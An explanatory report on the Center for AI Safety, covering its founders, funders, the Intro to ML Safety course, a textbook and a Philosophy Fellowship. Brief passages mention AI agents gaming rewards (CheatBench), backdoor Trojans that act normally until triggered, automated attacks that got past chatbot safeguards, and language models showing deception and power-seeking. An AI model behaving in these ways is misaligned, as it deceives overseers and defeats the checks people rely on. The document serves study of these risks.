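# The Center for AI Safety's courses, Philosophy Fellowship and compute cluster: who ran them and who paid

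## The Center for AI Safety, its leadership and its funders

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS, pronounced "case") is a San Francisco nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from artificial intelligence. Dan Hendrycks, a machine learning researcher, founded it in 2022 with Oliver Zhang. According to Cause IQ, a directory built on nonprofits' tax returns, CAIS legally formed in April of that year and started with a staff of five.

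The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) does research, field-building and the advocacy that made it famous. In May 2023 it published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. CAIS says over 700 researchers and public figures signed it, including the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Its relations with Anthropic have since soured. On November 18, 2026, ahead of Anthropic's stock market listing, CAIS signed a public protest called the MisAnthropic Statement. In *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), CAIS accused the company of a "reckless attempt" to build AI that improves itself.

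Field-building is work that brings people, skills and resources into a research field, as distinct from doing the research. In *CAIS Field Building*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) argues that AI safety is too big a problem for any single laboratory, so someone has to help the researchers who already work on it and make it easier for others to start. Its *Work overview* gives the aim as a thriving research ecosystem. The argument assumes that a shortage of trained people and equipment holds the field back, and each of CAIS's main programs addresses part of that shortage. The courses supply training, the fellowships bring in scholars from other disciplines, and the computing cluster supplies hardware that university groups often can't afford.

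### What CAIS means by safety

The terms "existential risk" and "ML safety" recur throughout what CAIS teaches and funds. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. ML safety is mostly experimental research on making machine learning systems less dangerous.

The second term owes its shape to a roadmap that Hendrycks wrote in 2021, before CAIS existed, with Nicholas Carlini, John Schulman and Jacob Steinhardt. Their paper, *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, divides the field into four problems, which the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS AI Safety Research* summarizes:

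- Robustness is withstanding hazards. An image classifier should still work in fog, or when an attacker has altered a few pixels.
- Monitoring is identifying hazards, for instance noticing that someone has planted a hidden function in a model.
- Alignment is steering a system toward what people want from it.
- Systemic safety is reducing the hazards of deployment, which lie partly outside the model, in the institutions and computer networks around it.

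A researcher can work on any of these without holding a view about extinction. A carmaker, for example, would care about robustness to fog. This helps CAIS build the field by recruiting from mainstream machine learning, where many people in 2022 regarded talk of existential risk as speculative.

### Dan Hendrycks

Hendrycks was well placed to recruit there because most people in the field already used something he had made. He earned his doctorate in computer science at the University of California, Berkeley, under Steinhardt and Dawn Song. The World Economic Forum's short biography *Dan Hendrycks* credits him with the GELU, a function inside neural networks that multiplies each input by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. BERT, GPT-3 and Vision Transformers use it.

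He is better known for benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare models. ImageNet-C measures how well image classifiers handle corrupted images. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across dozens of academic and professional subjects, and MATH is a set of competition problems. For several years, laboratories reported MMLU and MATH scores with nearly every new language model. Much of CAIS's work is still measurement. Recent examples include the Remote Labor Index (October 2025), which tests whether AI agents can complete paid freelance work, and CheatBench (September 2026), which measures how often agents game their rewards.

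Hendrycks also designed the 2022 course Intro to ML Safety and wrote the 2024 textbook *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*. He has set CAIS's direction and produced much of its research and most of its curriculum.

Some of CAIS's funders also funded Hendrycks personally. Open Philanthropy, later CAIS's largest known funder, supported his research through its AI Fellowship. Schmidt Sciences, which former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt set up with his wife Wendy, lists him in its *Community Perspective* as a 2023 AI2050 Early Career Fellow. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang published a paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*.

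### Advising AI companies

Hendrycks has also advised companies whose products CAIS worries about. In July 2023, Peters and Roth (2023) reported in *Dan Hendrycks appointed to advise Musk's xAI* that he was advising Elon Musk's new AI company. Hendrycks told Time that he held no equity in xAI and took a salary of $1 a year, to avoid conflicts of interest. He reasoned that xAI would probably become a leading company anyway, given Musk's resources, and that he would rather be there to advise on safety. In November 2024 he became an adviser to Scale AI, which prepares training data for other AI developers, for $12 a year (Fortune, 2024).

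The token salaries address the most basic concern, that a company could buy Hendrycks's opinion, but not the concern about access, which was valuable to both him and the companies. Fortune noted that Hendrycks was close to Musk and that hiring him might help Scale AI strengthen its ties to the incoming Trump administration. CAIS and Scale AI also work together on research, and Wang is a co-author of the Remote Labor Index. SCAI's *Dan Hendrycks* (2025), a contributor's biography from an AI conference in Singapore, still gave his xAI role as his title in April 2025.

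### Senior posts in 2026

In June 2026 CAIS created the post of president and gave it to Devin Kim, an engineer who had led work on post-training tools and research infrastructure for xAI's Grok models. Hendrycks remains executive director. According to CAIS's announcement, *CAIS Names Former xAI Leader Devin Kim President* (2026), Kim leads the research mission, organizational strategy and outside relations, and is responsible for strengthening field-building. The announcement does not mention Zhang.

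Kim's name was already on two CAIS papers from April and May 2026, one about the wellbeing of AI systems and one about political manipulation. A week after the appointment, he sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California court. He alleges that Jimmy Ba, an xAI co-founder and his supervisor, fired him in September 2025 for pressing safety concerns, just before he was due to present on the subject to the company's leaders. Neither company immediately responded to requests for comment, according to a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026). If his allegations are true, they count against the hope Hendrycks expressed in 2023 that safety advice from inside would do some good at xAI, because Kim had a leadership position there and says it was not enough.

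In the same announcement, CAIS launched the Frontier Security Institute, a Washington organization within the center that will work with the Pentagon, the intelligence agencies and Congress on their use of advanced AI. Isaac Harris runs the institute. He spent 23 years in the US Navy and later advised the Secretary of Defense on China. Jeremy Pelter, a former acting Secretary of Commerce, is its chief operating officer.

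CAIS had already hired its own chief operating officer, Josué Estrada, who previously held that job at the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative. Besides the usual duties, it made him responsible for a new effort to find long-term philanthropic partners, which is unusual for a chief operating officer.

### The programs in outline

| Year | Program | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Intro to ML Safety | Online course for people who already know deep learning |
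| 2023 | Philosophy Fellowship | Seven months of paid research for academic philosophers |
| 2023 | Compute cluster | Free use of graphics processors for safety researchers |
| 2024 | *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* | Textbook and online course for readers without a technical background |
| 2026 | AI and Society Fellowship | Three-month research program on AI's effects on society and the institutions to manage them |

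CAIS has also run many smaller projects. It organized a workshop and a competition at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine learning conference. It offered $2,000 scholarships to students who found a mentor in ML safety, and $250,000 in prizes for new safety benchmarks under the name SafeBench.

### The FTX money

CAIS's first large known donor was FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in November 2022. FTX transferred at least $6.5 million to CAIS that year. Cause IQ puts CAIS's 2022 expenses at $816,760, so the money would have covered about eight years at that rate, and CAIS can't have spent most of it before FTX collapsed.

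To repay a bankrupt company's creditors, the people winding it up can try to recover money it gave away shortly before the bankruptcy. On October 25, 2023, the FTX estate asked the federal bankruptcy court in Delaware for a subpoena against CAIS. It wanted information about the payments and any contracts behind them, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). This kind of subpoena is a demand for information and does not accuse the recipient of wrongdoing. The estate later collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits without suing them. That total does not show whether CAIS was one of them or returned any of the $6.5 million.

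### Open Philanthropy's four grants

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, is a grantmaker that mainly directs the fortune of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It made its first grant to CAIS in November 2022, the month FTX collapsed. Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety — General Support (2022)* lists the grant as $5,160,000 for general support, which CAIS could spend on anything within its mission.

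Open Philanthropy made three more grants within a year. In February 2023 it gave $1,433,000 for the Philosophy Fellowship and for prizes at NeurIPS. In April it gave $4,025,729 for general support, which it described as a continuation of the November grant. In October it gave $1,866,559 as an exit grant, which a funder makes when it has decided to stop funding an organization and wants to give it time to find other money. Open Philanthropy meant this grant to cover about a year of operations.

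Open Philanthropy gave no reason for ending its funding. The subpoena request also came in October 2023, but Open Philanthropy did not connect the two.

The four grants total $12,485,288, of which $11,052,288 was general support. Tax records confirm most of this amount. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, a profile compiled from grantmakers' filings, lists two payments recorded in 2023 from Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna. They add up to $9,185,729, exactly the sum of the November 2022 and April 2023 grants.

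### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

The other regular supporter is the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which recommends grants funded mostly by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. It publishes all its recommendations, which include grants to CAIS in each year from 2023 to 2026. The table lists these recommendations alongside Open Philanthropy's grants.

| Funder | When | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
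| Open Philanthropy | November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | February 2023 | $1,433,000 | Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS prizes |
| Open Philanthropy | April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| Open Philanthropy | October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support (exit grant) |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2023, two rounds | $931,000 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024, three grants | $2,168,000 | General support |
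| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2024 | $300,000 | Research relevant to the Bureau of Industry and Security |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2025 | $289,000 | General support |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 2026 | $135,000, plus up to $357,000 | General support |

The Bureau of Industry and Security is the US agency that controls exports of advanced chips. The extra $357,000 in 2026 is a matching pledge, which the fund pays only if CAIS raises money elsewhere. Excluding the pledge, the fund has recommended $3,823,000 for CAIS, nearly two thirds of it in 2024. Its support fell by almost 90% the following year, and most of the money offered for 2026 depends on other donors. Given this, it makes sense that Estrada's brief includes fundraising.

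In the 2026 round, many organizations received money from both Moskovitz and Tallinn, but CAIS received money only from Tallinn. This is consistent with Open Philanthropy's exit, but it is weak evidence of a continuing policy, since METR and the Centre for the Governance of AI, two well-regarded organizations in the same field, also received only Tallinn's money.

None of this includes the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a separate organization formed in 2023 for political advocacy. Its money should not be counted in what CAIS had to spend on its courses or cluster. US tax law limits how much a charity such as CAIS may lobby, but gives organizations of the Action Fund's type more freedom. Cause IQ lists the Action Fund's first-year revenue as $718,870. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has recommended $3,813,000 for it since 2023, within $10,000 of what it has recommended for CAIS. Tallinn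 has therefore backed the lobbying about as heavily as the research and field-building combined.

### Revenue, and what remains unexplained

CAIS did not shrink when Open Philanthropy stopped funding it. In 2024 it had revenue of $10.2 million and assets of $12.6 million, according to the tax filing in Lucido's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, another compilation of nonprofit filings. It paid its executive director $321,000 that year, while its highest salary the year before was $221,000.

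The sources of the $10.2 million are only partly clear. Grantable's profile for 2023 and 2024 includes $2,505,740 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, which manages charitable accounts for wealthy donors, so the original donor can't be identified from the foundation's name. Georgetown University gave $360,869. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation gave $333,333, a small share of the total but notable because the center campaigns about the dangers of what OpenAI builds.

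Even if every grant in that profile except Good Ventures' two arrived in 2024, those grants, the Survival and Flourishing Fund's recommendations for that year and the exit grant would total only a little over $8 million. The exit grant is included in case CAIS booked it late. At least $2 million came from elsewhere, perhaps from individuals, whom a US charity does not have to name publicly.

The larger difficulty in judging the programs is that the funders earmarked little of the money for specific projects. Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave CAIS, or recommended for it, roughly $16.3 million, of which about $1.7 million was for a stated project. CAIS could divide the rest as it liked between research, advocacy and field-building. Of the five programs in the first table, only the Philosophy Fellowship has a grant from either funder in its own name, and that grant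 also paid for conference prizes.

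## The Intro to ML Safety course and the textbook that followed

CAIS announced Intro to ML Safety in the summer of 2022. Newcomers to AI safety could already take AGI Safety Fundamentals, a course by Richard Ngo that had given hundreds of people an overview of the field's main ideas. CAIS praised Ngo's course in its announcement, but said that no course introduced experimental safety research and that none had the lectures, readings and assignments that would make it easier for a university to teach. It also said that most existing material assumed readers were unusually open to the idea of existential risk from AI, which it thought was a bad assumption to make about machine learning researchers.

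Hendrycks spent eight months on the course, with help from Oliver Zhang, Rui Wang, Jason Ding, Steven Basart, Thomas Woodside and Joshua Clymer. He wanted it to become the default starting point for machine learning researchers and undergraduates interested in safety. The course left out research that did not yet have an experimental side. CAIS put the lectures, slides and assignments online for free.

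### Seven parts, 23 lectures

| Part | Lectures | Assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Background | Introduction; deep learning review | One written, one programming |
| Hazard analysis | Risk decomposition; accident models; black swans | One written |
| Robustness | Adversarial robustness; black swan robustness | One written, one programming |
| Monitoring | Anomaly detection; interpretable uncertainty; transparency; Trojans; emergent behavior | One written, two programming |
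| Alignment | Honest models; power aversion; machine ethics | One written, one programming |
| Systemic safety | Better decision-making; cyberdefense; cooperative AI | None listed |
| Existential risk | Overview; possible hazards; balance of safety and capabilities; human-AI coevolution; review | Final reflection |

After the deep learning review, the course turns to hazard analysis, using ideas from industries that have long had to prevent accidents. In the Swiss cheese model, for example, every layer of protection has holes, so a safe system needs several layers. The lecture on black swans covers rare events with extreme effects.

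The next four parts cover the four problems in Hendrycks's 2021 roadmap in turn. In one lesson on robustness, an attacker looks for the small change to an image that most increases a classifier's error. *Summary of ML Safety Course*, notes by an engineer who took the course, describes two ways to find that change. The fast gradient sign method takes a single step in the direction that raises the error, and projected gradient descent takes many. Adversarial training then trains the classifier on the altered images. Students program several such methods.

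For the monitoring part, students build an anomaly detector, which should score unfamiliar inputs higher than familiar ones. They also try to detect Trojans, hidden behaviors that an attacker plants by tampering with the training data. A model with a Trojan acts normally until it receives a particular trigger. CAIS was interested in Trojans mainly because the methods for detecting them might also expose an AI that behaves well only until it has a chance to misbehave.

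One lecture in the alignment part distinguishes honesty from truthfulness. A model is honest if its output matches its internal representation of the facts, even if that representation is wrong. In the programming assignment, students use transparency tools to look for inconsistencies in language models trained to make ethical judgments.

Systemic safety covers uses of AI that would make the world better prepared for AI, such as forecasting tools for governments. The last part, on existential risk, lists ways AI might cause a catastrophe, including weapons, mass persuasion and proxy gaming, in which a system exploits an imperfect measure of what its designers want. It also warns against safety research that makes AI more powerful as a side effect. In the final assignment, students review the course and assess the arguments about AI safety for themselves.

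### A worked lesson: decomposing risk

The lecture on risk decomposition ties most of the course together. It breaks risk into three factors:

risk = hazard × exposure × vulnerability

The hazard is the source of danger, measured by its probability and severity. Exposure is how much people or systems come into contact with it, and vulnerability is how easily it damages them. For flu, the hazard depends on how common and severe the virus is, exposure on how often a person meets carriers, and vulnerability on how old or frail that person is.

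*Risk Decomposition*, an online page of Hendrycks's later textbook, applies the same factors to icy roads. Suppose, using invented figures, a road has a 10% chance of being icy on a winter morning and the worst crash would cost $50,000. The hazard is 0.1 × $50,000, or $5,000. If a driver goes out on half of the icy mornings, exposure is 0.5. If an icy trip causes, on average, 2% of the worst-case damage, vulnerability is 0.02. The risk is then $5,000 × 0.5 × 0.02, or $50 a morning.

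Staying home on half of those icy mornings halves exposure and cuts the risk to $25. Gritting the road so that it is icy half as often has the same effect, and so does a car that halves the average damage. Together, the three measures cut the risk to $6.25, an eighth of the original. So it makes sense to start with whichever factor is cheapest to reduce, and to work on several at once. But the factors can affect each other. If the driver buys the safer car and then goes out on every icy morning, the risk is back at $50.

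The course assigns a research area to each factor. Alignment reduces the hazard, monitoring reduces exposure and robustness reduces vulnerability, while systemic safety lowers risk in general. In a review, *My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course*, the same engineer, who had worked on safety in the oil and gas industry, objected to pairing monitoring with exposure. The engineer argued that exposure means being in contact with a danger, whereas monitoring uncovers a hidden one. Woodside replied to a related complaint that a detector could recognize a situation too dangerous for an AI system and stop the system from being used there. That would reduce exposure, but only if someone acts on the warning.

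### The trial with ML Safety Scholars

CAIS tested the course in summer 2022 in ML Safety Scholars, a paid online program mostly for undergraduates. Woodside (2022), who managed the program, describes it frankly in *ML Safety Scholars Summer 2022 Retrospective*. Nine teaching assistants worked on it: JJ Balisanyuka-Smith, Daniel Braun, Abra Ganz, Kaivu Hariharan, Joe Kwon, Nikiforos Pittaras, Ansh Radhakrishnan, Arush Tagade and Mohammad Taufeeque.

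More than 450 people applied. CAIS admitted just over 100, of whom 63 graduated and 41 dropped out. The stipend was $4,500, or $4,000 for students who skipped the final project. The money came from the regranting program of the FTX Future Fund, FTX's philanthropic arm, so students had probably received some of FTX's money before the exchange collapsed that November.

The curriculum, *Preparing for ML Safety Scholars*, allotted two weeks to machine learning and three to deep learning, both using other universities' courses, followed by three weeks on Hendrycks's course. Deep learning took longer than planned, and Woodside estimated that students spent only about two weeks on ML safety, so the trial of the new course was rather short.

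The workload was the main problem. CAIS had asked applicants whether they could spend 30 to 40 hours a week, but many thought the figure was exaggerated. Women were much more likely to drop out (odds ratio 5.5, 80% confidence interval 2.6 to 12). They more often cited other commitments or personal, family or health reasons. Woodside thought he should have offered extensions more actively and followed up with students who fell behind, especially women.

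He also suspected 19 students of plagiarism, and at least two of them seemed to have enrolled only for the money. He still defended the stipend, because most graduates said they could not have taken part without it.

Discussion groups did not go well either. Students had to attend one of three weekly sessions, but the course had too few assistants to lead small groups, and some students sat in breakout rooms where nobody else had a camera on.

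Of the 63 graduates, 44 said the program had made them think AI safety was a more important problem, and one said less important. Every graduate answered the survey because the final stipend depended on it, but no one who dropped out answered. Woodside planned to survey the students the following spring about what they had gone on to do, and called that the real test.

### The 2023 cohorts

CAIS dropped the Scholars program and ran Intro to ML Safety in 2023 as a standalone eight-week online course. The first cohort started in February and the second in June. James Aung was the participants' contact for course questions, and teaching assistants led the discussions.

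The new format avoided several of the problems of 2022. Applicants had to know deep learning, along with some calculus and linear algebra or statistics. The first cohort required about five hours a week and the second five to ten. Participants chose two of four programming assignments. CAIS cut the stipend to $500, so stipends for both cohorts would have cost about $50,000 even if everyone had collected it, while those for the 63 Scholars graduates could have cost up to $283,500.

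About 100 students, researchers and engineers took part across the two cohorts, according to *AISN #28* (2023), the Center for AI Safety newsletter's review of the year. The review does not include how many finished.

### What CAIS thought its student programs were worth

In July 2023 CAIS published a model of the cost-effectiveness of several student programs, including Scholars. The model measured benefit in quality-adjusted research years, or QARYs. One QARY is a year of full-time work, done now, by a research scientist of average ability at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness.

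For each participant the model multiplied these quantities and added up the result over 60 years:

QARYs = scientist-equivalence × ability × ∫ (hours × relevance × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI) dt

Scientist-equivalence was the weight given to a job. A professor counted as ten research scientists and a PhD student as a tenth of one. A program's benefit was the total with the program minus the total without it.

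CAIS illustrated this with an imaginary program that spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates. Each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and would work for 58 years, which gives 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs per student. Without the program, none of them would work on anything relevant to safety. The program therefore produces 11.6 QARYs in total, or 58 per million dollars. The full model replaced these assumptions with separate estimates for each real program.

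| Program | Cost | QARYs | QARYs per $1 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship (ten days, high school students) | $9,000,000 | 43 | 4.7 |
| ML Safety Scholars | $330,000 | 6.4 | 19 |
| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 |
| Comparison: one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | 170 |
| Comparison: one talented PhD student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | 35 |

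The Scholars program looked less cost-effective because CAIS assumed that the program only slightly changed the topics of participants' later research. The stipends in the table are scholarships CAIS offered to students who had found a mentor, and they look about 18 times as cost-effective as the Scholars program.

CAIS warned that its staff had guessed most of the inputs to these estimates quickly and then adjusted them for consistency. The absolute figures depend heavily on a discount of 20% for each year that research lies in the future. The estimate for Scholars was 340 QARYs before CAIS adjusted for this discount, for productivity and for people leaving the field, and 6.4 afterwards. CAIS also acknowledged that two plausible views about which research matters could produce results that differ a thousandfold.

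In a companion model for professionals, one $5,200 social event at NeurIPS scored 29,000 QARYs per million dollars, about 1,500 times the score for Scholars. It's hard to believe that a single social event is worth that much more per dollar than a summer of teaching. The model is useful for seeing which assumptions matter, but its rankings are weak evidence about the programs. CAIS expected Intro to ML Safety to do better than Scholars, but left it out of its model of student programs.

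### Is the case for existential risk too thin?

The engineer wrote the review through Refine, a program for new alignment researchers, about a month after the course's release. The reviewer liked the course's practical approach and its use of real safety engineering, but found the last part disappointing because it relied on surface-level arguments and famous people's opinions and did not explain step by step how today's systems could lead to a catastrophe. The reviewer found weapons the most concrete example and thought it was less clear how deceptive or persuasive AI would threaten humanity's survival. In the comments, the reviewer suggested that removing the lecture might be better than leaving it as it was.

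*My Thoughts on the ML Safety Course* also says that many techniques seemed specific to image classifiers, and the reviewer doubted they would help with much more powerful systems. Woodside agreed, but thought they could still give insight into robustness in general. The reviewer also suspected that adversarial robustness simply makes classifiers better, which would break the course's rule against advancing capabilities. Woodside replied that robust models tend to be less accurate.

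He said that CAIS had not finished the section on existential risk and would do so by the end of the fall. Another reader defended the light treatment, arguing that some students want only the technical content and might leave if the course seemed to require a belief in existential risk. That is a reasonable way to recruit from mainstream machine learning, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism, because explaining existential risk was one of the course's stated aims. The gap matters more because the final assignment asks students to judge arguments that the lectures only sketch.

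The reviewer had never worked in machine learning, and had watched the videos and browsed the review questions but had not done a cohort's readings or discussions. Scholars also read Joseph Carlsmith's long report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* and were asked in discussions for the strongest criticism of each research area. Woodside still wished he had included more counterarguments, such as the researcher Katja Grace's.

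By summer 2023 the syllabus included two CAIS papers that spell out the dangers in detail, *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* and *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*. These addressed the reviewer's complaint. Grace's counterarguments were not on the reading list, so CAIS had not addressed Woodside's complaint.

### What has aged

Hendrycks recorded most of the lectures before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The lessons on risk decomposition and accident models remain the most current because they don't depend on a particular kind of AI. The robustness material is more dated. Much of it concerns image classifiers, while CAIS's own research in 2023 included automated attacks that got past the safeguards of chatbots such as GPT-4 and Claude. None of the 23 lectures is about AI agents built on language models.

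Of the course's subjects, power aversion has changed most. In 2022 there was so little experimental work on it that CAIS postponed the lecture, and in early 2023 the site had slides for it but no recording. By July 2023, CAIS's staff were writing that language models already showed forms of deception and power-seeking.

CAIS replaced the planned lecture on human-AI coevolution with one on natural selection among AIs, and the 2023 cohorts read newer papers on interpreting language models. The course seems not to have changed since then. A copy of its site in Longterm Wiki's *Intro to ML Safety Course*, saved in March 2026, lists the same opening lectures as in early 2023 and still includes an invitation to express interest in the "next semester".

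Meanwhile, universities have built their own courses. Stanford's fall 2024 course relied mainly on technical research papers. UC San Diego's *DSC 291 Safety in Generative AI (Fall 2025)* (2025) had eight homework assignments, a project and a final quiz. Harvard taught an AI safety course in 2025 and 2026. CAIS had hoped that professors would adopt its course, but the universities' courses, which use newer material than its lectures, have partly filled the gap it saw in 2022.

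### A textbook for everyone else

By then CAIS had turned to readers with no technical background. In spring 2024 it put a textbook by Hendrycks online, and Taylor & Francis published it in print that December. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (2024), the post that launched the book, argues that making AI safe is a problem for society as well as for machine learning, so it requires ideas from several disciplines that no single text had combined.

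Hendrycks's textbook, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society*, has three parts. "AI and Societal-Scale Risks" explains how AI could cause a catastrophe and how current systems work. "Safety" covers individual AI systems, safety engineering and complex systems, whose behavior is hard to predict from their components. "Ethics and Society" discusses what goals AI should have and how companies and countries with competing interests could cooperate. It uses welfare economics and game theory, among other tools, and ends with a chapter on governance.

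The book divides its space very differently from the 2022 course. Robustness, monitoring and alignment, which had ten lectures, share one chapter of about 60 pages, while "Ethics and Society" takes up more than 200 pages, over 40% of the main text. The existential risk material moved from the end to the beginning. The opening chapter sorts the dangers into malicious use, competitive races, accidents within organizations and rogue AI, and gives scenarios for each, which is much closer to what the Refine reviewer had wanted.

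Hendrycks gives little space to many present harms, such as misinformation and loss of privacy, on the grounds that other authors already cover them well. A teacher who wants a general introduction to AI ethics would need a second book.

The online edition is free, and there is an audiobook. The open-access license lets anyone share the book for noncommercial purposes but not distribute an altered version. A professor can therefore assign it to students but can't publish an updated edition, which is a limitation because the field changes quickly.

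The book's front matter includes praise from the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, David Krueger and Boaz Barak. Barak says readers may disagree with some of Hendrycks's arguments and still find the book worth reading. But publishers choose endorsements to sell books, so these are no substitute for independent reviews.

A decision to teach from the book is somewhat better evidence. A student group in Groningen, the Netherlands, had taught Ngo's course, by then called AI Safety Fundamentals, to more than 40 students over two years. On its *Courses* page, the group announced that it would switch to CAIS's new course for 2024–25 because it wanted the broader scope, which includes malicious use and people's growing dependence on AI. But it made this choice before it had taught the course.

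### From 240 participants to Coursera

CAIS ran the first course based on the book from July to October 2024. Participants met online in small groups with a facilitator for nine weeks, then spent four weeks on a project of their own. The course was free and took about five hours a week. It had 240 participants, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #45* (2024), more than twice as many as the two ML safety cohorts of 2023 combined. CAIS again did not say how many finished, which matters because about 40% of the Scholars had not finished.

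At least three more cohorts followed, in spring, summer and winter 2025. CAIS looked for participants well outside computer science. *AI Safety Opportunity for Politics and IR Researchers and Professionals* (Edson, 2025) advertised the summer cohort to a mailing list of political scientists. Edson did the same for the winter cohort, which ran until February 2026.

The projects CAIS picked as the best were quite varied. In spring 2025 they included Alexander Golubski's study of whether China might centralize its computing power and Joseph Chiarenzelli's study of how company insiders could help keep AI safe. Both summer winners were technical, and one was Sachit Malik's method for detecting when an attacker takes over the workflow of a group of AI agents. So the course for nonspecialists attracted some people with the skills sought for Intro to ML Safety.

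The online course platform Coursera also hosts a shorter version. The book's website, *Introduction to AI Safety, Ethics, and Society* (Hendrycks, 2024), describes this version as free, abridged and updated. The three modules cover what AI can do and what drives its progress, the major risks, and governance. None is devoted to technical safety research, the whole subject of the 2022 course.

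## The Philosophy Fellowship and its fellows

CAIS paid academic philosophers to do conceptual research, which clarifies the ideas and arguments of AI safety through analysis. Intro to ML Safety had left out this and other non-experimental research.

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) described a philosopher's job in the fellowship as finding an unclear concept in the safety literature, analyzing it with the help of existing philosophy, and publishing the result so that researchers and policymakers can rethink their priorities. *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* includes the sample question of whether advanced AI could pose an existential risk and, if so, how. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "goal" or "power", and an experiment won't help them until they agree on what to measure.

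The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) cited Nick Bostrom, Peter Railton and David Chalmers as precedents on the fellowship's *About Us* page. Bostrom is the clearest precedent, because his 2014 book *Superintelligence* popularized several of the arguments the fellows later examined. The last of CAIS's steps is the doubtful one, because philosophy journals are slow and few engineers read them.

### Seven months of paid research

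*Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) invited PhD students and postdocs to apply for a program running from January to August 2023, and offered a $60,000 grant, student fees and a housing stipend. CAIS chose a more senior group than the announcement suggested. At least three of the twelve fellows were professors, and another was a senior research fellow.

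Fellows worked full time. In the comments under *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Zhang told a prospective applicant that fellows could continue their own research during working hours if it suited the program, and otherwise in their free time.

CAIS brought in 13 guest speakers. Nine were philosophers or ethicists, including Railton, Hilary Greaves and Shelly Kagan. The other four were AI researchers, among them Rohin Shah and Victoria Krakovna of DeepMind.

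Halfway through the fellowship, the fellows posted drafts on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers discuss each other's work. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables* collects them. Posting there let technical readers see the work well before a journal would have published it.

It is not clear who ran the fellowship day to day. CAIS's program page lists fellows, speakers and news, but no manager. Edson's name comes first on the announcement, Zhang answered applicants' questions, and Hendrycks seems to have helped fellows post their drafts. Edson, who later recruited for CAIS's courses, is perhaps the most likely organizer, but that is a guess.

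### What the $1,433,000 bought

At the advertised rate of $60,000 each, twelve fellows would have cost $720,000, about half of Open Philanthropy's $1,433,000 grant. This is only an estimate, since CAIS may have agreed different terms with fellows who needed different support, such as a professor on a university salary and a PhD student.

The other $713,000 had to cover housing, fees and speakers, as well as the NeurIPS prizes and, according to Open Philanthropy, a workshop on adversarial robustness. Even if the whole grant had gone to the fellowship, it would have been about $119,000 per fellow.

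Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023) dates the award to February 2023. By then NeurIPS 2022 was over and the fellowship was scheduled to have started, so CAIS must have begun with other money or a promise of this grant.

### The twelve fellows

CAIS's news about the fellowship covers ten of the fellows. Two profiles on its site, *Frank Hong* and *Harry Lloyd*, cover the other two.

| Fellow | Post in 2023 | Subject during the fellowship | Latest confirmed post |
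|---|---|---|---|
| Mitchell Barrington | PhD student, University of Michigan | Absolute constraints on AI | Unconfirmed |
| William D'Alessandro | Postdoc, Munich Center for Mathematical Philosophy | Moral rules and AI safety | Postdoc, University of Oxford (2025) |
| J. Dmitri Gallow | Senior research fellow, Australian Catholic University | Power-seeking | Research affiliate, MINT Lab (2025) |
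| Simon Goldstein | Associate professor, Australian Catholic University | Language agents; shutdown | Associate professor, University of Hong Kong (2026) |
| Jacqueline Harding | PhD student, Stanford University | What language models represent | PhD student, Stanford University (2025) |
| Frank Hong | Incoming postdoc, University of Hong Kong | Sharing resources with AI | Postdoc, University of Hong Kong (2026) |
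| Cameron Kirk-Giannini | Assistant professor, Rutgers University–Newark | AI wellbeing; conflict between AIs | Unconfirmed |
| Nicholas Laskowski | Unconfirmed | Language models in human-subject research | Unconfirmed |
| Harry Lloyd | PhD student, Yale University | Moral uncertainty and machine ethics | Unconfirmed |
| Robert Long | Unconfirmed | Language models in human-subject research | Co-founder, Eleos AI Research (2024) |
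| Nathaniel Sharadin | Assistant professor, University of Hong Kong | AI regulation; publishing AI research | Unconfirmed |
| Elliott Thornley | Recent Oxford doctorate | Shutdown | Postdoctoral associate, MIT (2026) |

MINT Lab is a research group on the philosophy of AI, and Eleos is a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could have welfare.

The fellows held different views. Barrington (2023), in *Absolutist AI*, argued for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts however much good they might do. D'Alessandro (2023), in *Is Deontological AI Safe?*, examined possible dangers of AI that follows deontology, the family of moral theories built on duties and rules, and so gave readers reason to question whether rule-following AI would be safe. Both positions can be right, because a designer can choose a few constraints purely for safety without giving an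 AI a whole moral theory.

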